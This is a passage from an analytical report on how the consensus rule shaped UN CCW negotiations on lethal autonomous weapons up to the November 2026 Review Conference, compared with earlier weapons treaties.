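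The rules of procedure offer another opportunity for a veto. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the parties held their 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules only if observers faced restrictions. According to Reaching Critical Will, a similar dispute a year earlier kept states from confirming the rules at all.

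The mandate comes next. It determines what a group may work on, for how long, and whether it may negotiate or only discuss. It is probably the most valuable thing to block, because a narrow mandate restricts the work for years, as the expert group's latest one did. The number of meeting days also needs consensus.

A group needs consensus to adopt its final report. Delegations can fight over very small points, and Acheson recalls hours of debate about whether to include the document number of an earlier report. A state that dislikes the group's conclusions can withhold its agreement, leaving the others to choose between a report with less in it and no report at all.

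Each decision that requires consensus gives opponents another chance to block a proposal. If a proposal has to survive five decisions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing without objection, its chance of surviving all five is 59 per cent. In practice the decisions are not independent, since the same few states tend to object each time, but one objection at any stage is still enough to block the proposal. An opponent that is happy with the present lack of rules also loses nothing if the talks stall.

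The consensus requirement does not always block progress. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, though the report was easier to accept because it left open whether the rules would be binding.

### States that stay silent behind an objector

When a negotiation fails, observers usually know which states objected, but not which others would have. Once one delegation has blocked a text, others that dislike it have no reason to speak. Ebo and Prizeman describe how states can "hide behind" the objector, which makes the opposition look more isolated than it is. The silent states keep their good relations with the treaty's supporters and may join them in expressing regret at the result.

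A vote would reveal some of the states that have reservations about a treaty but don't openly object when decisions are made by consensus. In 2013, after three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, it went to a vote in the General Assembly, where those three voted against it and another 23 abstained. The abstainers had various reasons, and abstaining is milder than opposing, but they would not have appeared on a list of the states that blocked consensus.

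This means that removing one objector to binding rules on autonomous weapons might achieve less than campaigners hope. Russia is the most visible opponent. If it dropped its objections, the United States and Israel would have to decide whether to object openly or accept rules they have argued against. Some UN bodies that work by consensus take non-binding indicative votes on disputed proposals. Such a vote in the CCW would at least show how much opposition there is, so the quieter opponents would probably resist holding one.

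### A model with seven states

To see how the voting rule affects the outcome, suppose seven states are negotiating restrictions on a weapon. Strictness runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 10, a complete ban. Each state will accept any restriction up to its own maximum, and the maximums are 0, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The negotiators adopt the strictest restriction that as many states as the voting rule requires will accept.

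Under consensus, all seven states must accept the rule, so the state with a limit of 0 keeps the rule at 0. A two-thirds vote needs five states. Five accept a rule of 4, but only four accept anything stricter, so the result is 4. A simple majority needs four states and produces a rule of 6.

States that vote against a treaty will not join it, which weakens the case for majority voting. Suppose that only states willing to accept the rule join, and that the state with a limit of 0 holds 35 per cent of the weapons, the state with a limit of 3 holds 25 per cent, and the other five hold 8 per cent each. A crude measure of the treaty's effect is its strictness multiplied by the share of weapons it covers.

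| Strictness of the rule | States that join | Share of weapons covered | Strictness × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (consensus) | 7 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 65% | 1.95 |
| 4 (two-thirds vote) | 5 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 6 (simple majority) | 4 | 32% | 1.92 |

The strict rule and the mild one have almost the same effect. A rule of 6 is twice as strict as a rule of 3, but it covers about half as many weapons because the second-largest holder stays out. The two-thirds vote produces a rule of 4, which does worse than either because it is just strict enough to lose that holder but adds little strictness. States with the votes for a strict rule might therefore do better to adopt a milder one.

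The result depends heavily on the second-largest holder. If its limit is 1 instead of 3, it will not join a rule of 3, which then covers only 40 per cent of the weapons and scores 1.20. Weakening the rule to 1 would bring this state in but score only 0.65. The rule of 6 still scores 1.92 and is now clearly the best option. Concessions are worth making only to a state that will join because of them.

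Consensus can also score highest. If the largest holder's limit in the original example is 2 rather than 0, all seven states accept a rule of 2, which covers every weapon and scores 2.00, slightly more than any alternative. So consensus scores highest in this model only if the most reluctant major power will accept a substantive limit.

The model leaves out several things. It treats strictness as a single scale, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict about targeting people and lenient about missile defence. It treats governments' limits as fixed, although governments change their positions in response to argument, elections and wars. Many governments also care who else joins, and the second-largest holder might refuse any rule that the largest has not accepted. States may conceal their true limits to extract concessions. The share of weapons a state owns is a poor guide to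 how it would use them, and a treaty may influence states outside it by making the weapon harder to buy or more embarrassing to use. The model also multiplies strictness by coverage, but anyone who thinks a complete ban on a few arsenals is worth more than light limits on many would choose a different formula.

Political scientists discuss the same problem as a trade-off between a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes states' behaviour, and its breadth, meaning how many states take part. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group can achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with its most committed members and admits others later than if it includes everybody at the start. Latecomers then have to accept rules they had no chance to weaken. In the model, this argument favours starting with the rule of 6 and waiting.

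Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that much of the trade-off between wide membership and strong obligations comes from assuming that every member must accept the same obligations. If a treaty lets members commit to different levels, adding a reluctant state need not weaken the duties of the rest. The CCW already allows some of this by letting parties choose which protocols to accept. States could put mild limits on autonomous weapons in one protocol and a ban on targeting people in another, and the military powers could join only the first. But under consensus, a state can block the adoption of a protocol that it never intended to join.

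### The case for consensus

Governments are especially unwilling to be outvoted on security, and they have more reason to follow a rule they helped to write. Ebo and Prizeman report that many states regard consensus as essential to credible results that governments will implement. UNCITRAL records that the General Assembly's procedural annex calls consensus desirable when it contributes to the "effective and lasting settlement of differences". If a dispute arises later, no party to the consensus can dismiss the text as something its rivals pushed through.

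The states that own a weapon are the ones that would have to give it up. The consensus rule has helped keep militarily important states in the CCW, including some that doubt the need for new rules on autonomous weapons. By contrast, no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the nuclear ban treaty, which states adopted by vote in 2017. France complained that the treaty "will not lead to any weapons being dismantled". If Russia, the United States and Israel stay away from a treaty on autonomous weapons adopted by vote, its rules will apply mainly to the states that supported it.

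Rosert wants to replace consensus but concedes that it has some advantages. States are more likely to comply with norms that everyone has accepted, and governments that oppose a norm may gradually adjust their positions if they keep hearing the arguments for it. They will not hear those arguments if the treaty's supporters leave to meet on their own.

Consensus has worked well in the UN's trade law commission. Its members agreed in 1968 to decide by consensus as far as possible and to vote if that failed. By 2007 they had held one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a recommendation about moving the commission's secretariat to Vienna. Where they could not agree on parts of a draft treaty, they put those parts in square brackets and left them for a later conference. But trade lawyers all gain from a common rule, even one they would have written differently, while a government that expects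 a military advantage from autonomous weapons may prefer no rule at all.

Consensus also protects minorities, because without it a majority of small states could write rules for weapons they do not own and threats they do not face. This protection matters less for treaties, since an outvoted state has no duties under a treaty unless it joins. It does lose influence over the wording, and it may come under political pressure to comply with a standard it opposed. States have a real interest in avoiding this, as India's concern about stigmatising the technology illustrates, but that interest hardly justifies a power to stop other states from making a treaty among themselves.

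The claim about compliance also deserves less weight. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. In the seven-state model, every state would comply with a rule of 0 because it would require nothing of them.

### The case against consensus

Mexico told the First Committee in October 2024 that "Consensus can no longer be viewed as an imperative" and complained that a veto over procedure was serving the interests of a few states. In January 2025 Canada urged the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s, to move beyond a "zero-sum game of de facto vetoes". Canada is a NATO member with moderate positions on disarmament, so impatience with consensus extends beyond the states that supported a nuclear ban.

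The most common complaint is that consensus leads to the lowest common denominator. Delegations remove whatever the most reluctant state opposes, and the result may be little better than no agreement. After the Review Conference, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a "softened agreement" and said any CCW deal was likely to rest on a low common denominator. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) made a similar criticism five years earlier, when a few countries blocked progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons.

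A weak consensus text can do harm. Hartwell and Spilman report the view that thin consensus documents damage the NPT by hiding disagreements that return at the next conference. They also cite practitioners who see little correlation between what NPT parties agree on paper and what they do afterwards, and nuclear-armed states have often reinterpreted or ignored earlier commitments. These findings concern nuclear disarmament, where the gap between states with and without the weapons is unusually wide, but they still give reason to doubt that every state that lets a text pass really supports it.

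Critics also object that the practice rewards obstruction. Supporters of a rule must persuade every state, but a state that wants no rule can stay silent until the decision and then object without offering an alternative. Acheson argues that consensus no longer protects minorities and instead protects "those who wish to dominate". That is too sweeping because small states can also block a text, though they face much more pressure to give way than Russia or the United States does.

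Caughley's argument for a voting option seems the most useful because it does not require giving up on agreement. If delegations know that a vote is possible, an extreme position becomes risky, and a reluctant state has a reason to trade its support for changes while its support still matters. Negotiators reach stronger compromises than they would if any state could simply wait. In their note, the UN lawyers similarly suggest making consensus the preferred method but not the only one, so that no participant can "hold the others to ransom".

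Experience in other forums suggests that such a rule would rarely lead to a vote. NPT parties have never used their voting rule to adopt a decision. Members of the nuclear ban treaty chose voting rules to avoid vetoes, yet took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. They may agree more because the treaty's opponents never joined, but the record conflicts with the fear that a voting option would destroy the habit of compromise.

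### What Ebo and Prizeman recommend

Ebo and Prizeman, who both work in the UN's disarmament office but write in a personal capacity, expect consensus to remain the normal method in disarmament. They also find a trend towards setting up negotiations under the General Assembly's rules, which allow voting. The First Committee already votes far more than the Assembly's other main committees. At the 2025 session, it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted and took another 160 votes on individual paragraphs. The committee on social and humanitarian issues votes on about a third of its texts, and the committees on budgets and law rarely vote. Governments are therefore quite used to outvoting one another on disarmament, as long as the result is a recommendation.

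Their main proposal is to use different rules for different kinds of decisions. States could keep consensus for substance but decide procedural questions by vote, so that no single state could prevent a discussion from starting. They could also require consensus for commitments that governments must carry out at home and accept a lower threshold for political declarations. When a state wants to dissociate itself from an outcome, others should ask whether its objection is central to the subject or peripheral, such as an objection to a reference to gender in a report on cybersecurity. The authors add that states should view outcomes with broad majority support more positively and consider abstentions as well as votes against.

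Separating procedural decisions from substantive ones would help most with agendas and rules, where a single objection does the most damage and is least justified. It would help less with the question that divided the CCW in November 2026. Supporters could call a negotiating mandate procedural because it only starts a process, but Russia would answer that a decision to negotiate a binding treaty is plainly substantive. The parties would then have to settle which kind of decision it was, and under present practice they would seek consensus on that too.

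Under the proposal on commitments that governments must carry out at home, a protocol on autonomous weapons would need consensus, because it would require changes to military orders and probably to national law. Yet Ebo and Prizeman suggest in a footnote that more flexible procedures could plausibly win broad support for some norms of humanitarian law, whereas rules on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people resembles other humanitarian rules, and a majority could sensibly adopt it without the main military powers. Limits on how many a state may own would be closer to nuclear arms control, and would achieve little unless the states that own them agreed.

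## How consensus shaped the talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The CCW parties have renewed their talks on autonomous weapons several times since 2014, each time by consensus. The early mandates allowed only discussion. Later ones covered "possible measures", then the elements of an instrument and finally, in November 2026, an instrument itself. None authorised states to negotiate a treaty.

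### From discussion to elements

The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties asked for a meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, and the resulting reports informed their annual meetings. The Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group in 2016.

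In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles prohibit nothing, so governments with opposite views on a treaty could all accept them. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a "minimalistic outcome document" from this period and reports that Russia and the United States objected to references to human control. Russia also opposed mentioning what the group's future work might produce.

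By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many states wanted to negotiate a treaty. The parties instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The verb "elaborate", which disappointed campaigners in 2026, was already in use in 2021, but "possible measures" was so vague that the group could comply without drafting any rules.

When the group met in March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, so delegations had to continue informally. Russia raised procedural objections again at the CCW's annual meetings in 2023 and 2024, and at the Review Conference in 2026.

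The parties agreed on more productive wording in November 2023, when they asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Austria could work on the elements in the belief that they would become a treaty, while Russia could take part without accepting that they would. This allowed three years of detailed drafting, but it also postponed the dispute about legal force to the Review Conference, where any party could block a decision.

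Support for opening negotiations grew as the draft developed. Automated Decision Research records that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was 76. Some supporters also worried about what the group was removing to preserve consensus. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that Belgium warned before the final session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

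### The General Assembly's votes

Over the same period the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons every year. The figures below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Draft of October 2026 | 163–5–9 | No vote reported by early December 2026 |

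Support hardly changed over the four years, but the states' requests became more ambitious. In 2023 they asked only for governments' views, and they later called for the consultations held in New York in May 2025. Those consultations were open to states outside the CCW but had no power to negotiate.

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and asked the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained. Because the draft used the neutral word "instrument", the 163 votes in favour show support for negotiations, but not necessarily for a binding treaty.

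### The Secretary-General's deadline

In his July 2023 policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. He and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the deadline in a joint appeal that October. The appeal asked states to finish negotiations by 2026, although ABC News describes the deadline as one for launching them.

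Guterres and Spoljaric issued another joint appeal in August 2026, when a treaty that year was no longer realistic. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026) reports that they urged states to start negotiating and to quickly adopt clear prohibitions and restrictions. Kampmark's *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (2026) reports that they wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

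In a video message to the Review Conference, Guterres again asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for a treaty. Neither has a vote in the CCW, and the 2026 deadline was not binding. But it gave treaty supporters a date to cite and made it easier to describe any result short of a treaty that year as a failure.

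### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

When the group's last session opened on 31 August, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the task was to formulate elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript. The report is dated 4 September, the session's final day, but delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

The group adopted a description of the weapons and a list of measures states should take to comply with humanitarian law. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents, gives the fullest summary. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and make sure they can stop or disable a weapon where feasible. The measures also cover biased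 data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine, as the group had already agreed in 2019.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group removed at the insistence of states including Russia and the United States:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
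- international law other than humanitarian law
- the mention of ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Some of these deletions have practical consequences. If rules cover only a weapon's use, a government can develop it freely until it reaches the battlefield. Limiting the text to humanitarian law leaves out peacetime uses such as border control. The deleted words about predictability would have supported the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects users cannot foresee. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said in a working paper that this ban had broad support but was not included in the final text.

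The group probably kept the general principle of human control but lost some of the details. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, credits the report with affirming that human control and judgement are needed to comply with the law, and considers the text good enough to start negotiations. *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean news magazine 한겨레21, is more pessimistic and reports that phrases on human control and protection had been dropped.

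The ICRC also complained that the group had merely confirmed general principles and had not agreed on any substantive prohibitions or restrictions. Lawyers also had doubts about the description of the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" This is a fair question about any text that Austria and Russia both accept but expect to lead to different outcomes.

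### Rival proposals for the next mandate

The parties now had to decide what to do with the elements. In October the seven states that led the call for a protocol submitted a draft mandate. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They left the specific prohibitions to the negotiators. In their conference paper they argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements through negotiation rather than another round of discussion.

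Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons at the Review Conference, released a more moderate draft on 23 October. It kept the goal of a protocol but gave negotiators until 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year. Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss president-designate of the conference, then consulted delegations privately.

The United States set out its alternative in a paper dated 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that a non-binding instrument would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when militaries use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under its plan, the group would produce a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the Eighth Review Conference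 in 2031.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | Instrument, legal status open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The parties agreed to Schialer's deadline and the number of meeting days the United States wanted, but adopted neither side's position on legal force. The compromise was uneven because the United States and Russia can object again in 2028.

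### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

On Monday 16 November Russia blocked adoption of the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes this to a dispute over observers' rights. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the issue was the European Union's right to speak as an observer. Speaking personally, Rauf said many delegations resent the EU's strong interventions on Ukraine and its relative silence on Gaza, a complaint unrelated to autonomous weapons.

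The conference met informally for the rest of the week and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Early in the week a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the seven-state plan for 2027. The negotiators then rewrote the mandate several times over two days.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these changes, and the table follows its sequence. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty and whose founder publicly criticised the result.

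| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A protocol | Left to the negotiations |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
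| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | Under discussion |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The "framework protocol" that appeared on Friday puzzled delegates, because the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols. During the night supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At one point they tried "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption as well.

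According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the draft no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were both gone from the text ninety minutes later.

Other sources support parts of this account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from Friday evening, describes how Russia repeatedly took the floor to object and propose small amendments. Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the original deadline approached. A draft that Reuters saw at that stage included a request for states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Rauf also said that the reference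 to prohibitions and restrictions was removed at Russia's insistence.

The conference's final document confirms the outcome. 日本時事新聞, which worked from the version that the UN's disarmament office labelled as adopted, reports that the decision does not contain the word "negotiate" and leaves the instrument's legal nature open. The document also records that the parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure, and that they could not formally review how the convention was working. It doesn't name the states that objected or give their reasons, so the claim that Russia rejected particular words rests on reports from people following closed talks, although it fits Russia's public position. There is less evidence about which words the United States opposed that night, but its general opposition is clear from its own paper, and Ziegler names it among the states that opposed a mandate to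 negotiate a ban.

### What the parties adopted

The expert group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs to be codified and developed, so new rules remain possible. The parties formally endorsed the elements from September as the basis for this work.

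The group will meet for ten days a year, as it did under its previous mandate. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting, held from 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will submit its own report in 2028. That report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties also agreed to add a full-time staff member to the small unit that supports the convention.

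The loss of the word "protocol" matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", because in UN usage a mandate to elaborate can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted in 2024. But the Assembly had specified a convention from the start. The CCW group must first recommend by consensus whether its work should become a treaty, and the parties must then agree to adopt it, so opponents can object at both stages.

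### Progress or failure

Switzerland called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a foreign ministry statement that Ziegler reproduces. Jurist reports that Thöni and the ministry defended the compromise by noting that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be judged either way, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

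Critics compared the outcome with what most states had asked for. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate but considered the overwhelming support for negotiations a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said they had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

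Tegmark's description is too harsh, because drafting an instrument is more than talking. The 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and the group can now turn them into a complete text. If it succeeds, states can accept or reject specific wording in 2028 instead of arguing about whether to start writing. Switzerland is right to call that progress within the CCW.

Even so, the step is small for a process that began in 2014. The group could spend its 20 days restating existing law and then fail to agree on whether the result should be binding. The parties would then have met the terms of their mandate without restricting any weapon. Rauf called the outcome a missed opportunity, which seems fair, given that most participants supported a protocol at the start of the week.

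### What a vote would have changed

If the conference had voted, it would almost certainly have kept the word "negotiate". Three weeks before it ended, 163 of the UN's 193 members had voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which is close to the text that Russia reportedly rejected at two in the morning. Of the 128 CCW parties, only the Holy See and Palestine are not UN members. Even if all 30 UN members that did not vote for the resolution were CCW parties, 96 parties must have supported it, which is more than two thirds of the total. Some of them might have been more cautious about a real mandate than about a recommendation, but the margin is wide.

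It is harder to say whether "protocol" would have survived. A clear majority reportedly backed it early in the week, and campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument. But a state that is open to a treaty might not vote to negotiate one, and some governments care a great deal about whether the United States takes part. Supporters would probably have won a simple majority, but a two-thirds majority of all 128 parties is less certain. That would have taken 86 votes, so even if all 98 states are CCW parties, supporters could have lost only 12 of them without winning over others.

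The conference never adopted rules under which anyone could call such a vote. Russia's objection on Monday therefore also removed the obvious opportunity to propose a voting rule, whether or not Russia intended this.

Consensus also affected the result through the supporters' own choices. Any of the seven states could have blocked the final text, just as Russia could have blocked a stronger one. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had called a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but supporters accepted one. As the talks ran late on Friday, Frederico Meyer of Brazil said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", and warned that having no deal would be terrible for the UN. Russia could accept that outcome much more easily, so its threat to leave without a deal was more credible, which gave it a great deal of bargaining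 power under consensus.

Opponents also made concessions under the consensus rule. Russia had wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion but accepted a mandate to draft an instrument. The United States had proposed a non-binding text and a mandate running to 2031 but accepted a 2028 deadline and agreed to leave the question of legal force open. If a majority had outvoted them, the mandate would have been stronger, but they would not have made these concessions.

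A vote would not have resolved the underlying disagreement. The United States, Russia and Israel had just opposed even a non-binding call for negotiations, so they would have been very unlikely to ratify the resulting protocol. Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient, and a different voting rule would not change that position. Supporters had not agreed on the protocol's contents either. The seven states left the prohibitions blank, and the December 2025 draft of the elements contained no specific rule on weapons that target people, which campaigners most want to ban. A successful vote in Geneva would have started negotiations in 2027 with those questions still open and the main military powers either absent or opposed.

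## What consensus and voting have each produced in earlier weapons treaties

Since the mid-1990s, states have adopted some weapons treaties by consensus and written others in coalitions that left the consensus forums. Twice they have used a General Assembly vote to adopt a text that a consensus forum had blocked. The table covers nine attempts. Times run from the decision to negotiate to the adoption of a text, except for the CCW protocols of 1995 and 1996, which are timed from the start of expert preparations. The last column covers only the United States, Russia, China and India.

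| Text | Route | Time | Parties | Powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | CCW, consensus | 20 months | About 110 | None |
| Amended protocol on mines (1996) | CCW, consensus | 27 months | About 107 | None |
| Protocol on explosive remnants of war (2003) | CCW, consensus | 11 months | About 98 | None |
| Protocol on cluster munitions (failed in 2011) | CCW, consensus | 4 years, no text | – | – |
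| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Coalition (Ottawa Process) | 11 months | 162 | All four |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Coalition (Oslo Process) | 15 months | 112 | All four |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | UN conference, vote | 6 months | About 75 | All four |
| Nuclear test ban treaty (1996) | Conference on Disarmament, then Assembly vote | 32 months | About 178, not in force | All four |
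| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | UN conference, then Assembly vote | 40 months | About 117 | United States, Russia, India |

The routes differ less clearly in speed than campaigners suggest. The CCW produced its protocol on explosive remnants in 11 months, as fast as the Ottawa Process produced the Mine Ban Treaty. The routes differ much more clearly in membership. All four powers accepted all three CCW protocols, but only China has fully joined any of the five treaties that states adopted in other ways, and it has joined only the Arms Trade Treaty, in 2020. The value of the CCW's wider membership depends on what its protocols required.

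### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It often comes up in debates about autonomous weapons because states banned the weapon before any army had used it widely. Sweden proposed a ban in 1986, and the ICRC then spent several years consulting military and medical experts, so the 20 months in the table came at the end of a much longer effort. The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. The CCW's first Review Conference adopted the protocol a few weeks later.

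The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable one for sale. But no army had built its tactics around these lasers, so governments were giving up an option they had hardly begun to use.

The wording also meant that armies had to give up little. The ban covers only lasers for which permanent blindness is an intended combat function. Armies kept their range-finders, target designators and even lasers that damage an enemy's optical sights, although these can blind someone by accident. The protocol does not prohibit developing or possessing a blinding laser. Rich armies also had their own reasons to want the weapon banned, because it would have been cheap and portable, and they depend on highly trained pilots and on soldiers who look through magnifying optics.

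No army is confirmed to have used a permanently blinding laser in combat since 1995. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the protocol banning such weapons, because lasers that dazzle people temporarily serve much the same purpose and remain legal. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser, which the protocol does not forbid.

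The laser ban shows that the CCW can adopt a real prohibition with the agreement of every major power, but those powers gave up very little by accepting it. They gave up even less in 1980, when the CCW's first protocol banned weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect, because hardly any army wanted such weapons.

### What the CCW agreed on mines and other munitions

Antipersonnel mines were a harder test of the consensus method, because armies had tens of millions of them in stock. The 1996 protocol bans only undetectable ones. Parties may still use mines that do not self-destruct if they keep them in marked, fenced and monitored areas. The protocol also let parties postpone some of its requirements for up to nine years. Human Rights Watch quotes a judgment that the protocol was "overly complex and insufficiently stringent" for the scale of the crisis.

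The protocol did change some arsenals. India and Pakistan, which have stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, reported that all the mines they had made since 1997 were detectable. Russia, one of the heaviest users of mines, accepted the protocol in 2005. Yet *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of ICBL-CMC, the joint campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, finds that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022 and contaminated vast areas of land. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to mark and fence minefields. Consensus helped bring Russia under the protocol's rules, but those rules did not restrain it in a major war.

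The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is the most encouraging precedent for the mandate that the CCW parties adopted in November 2026. In December 2002 the parties told a working group to negotiate "an instrument" on clearing unexploded munitions after a conflict, without specifying that it would be binding. Eleven months later they adopted a binding protocol, which shows that a mandate with vague wording can still lead to a binding text.

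The protocol was easy to accept, however. Parties must clear unexploded munitions from territory they control once fighting ends, and they must record what they fired and share the information, but several of these duties apply only as far as feasible. The protocol doesn't restrict any weapon, so a government could join without removing any shells from its stockpile.

Agreement on cluster munitions was harder to reach. These bombs, shells or rockets scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, many of which don't explode until somebody disturbs them. At the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, several states rejected a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them, months after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start negotiations outside the CCW. The CCW began its own talks the following year, and these continued after other states adopted a complete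 ban in 2008. A Human Rights Watch statement carried in Common Dreams' *Russia/Georgia* (2009) described a meeting in Geneva at which the United States, China, Russia and other opponents of the ban sought "a separate, far weaker treaty".

The draft that reached the 2011 Review Conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that met technical standards and would have had up to 12 years to phase out the rest. The United States said this would immediately prohibit more than two million of its own cluster munitions. This time the supporters of a ban blocked consensus. About 50 states, most of which had joined or signed the 2008 convention, refused to adopt a text that would have approved weapons they had just outlawed.

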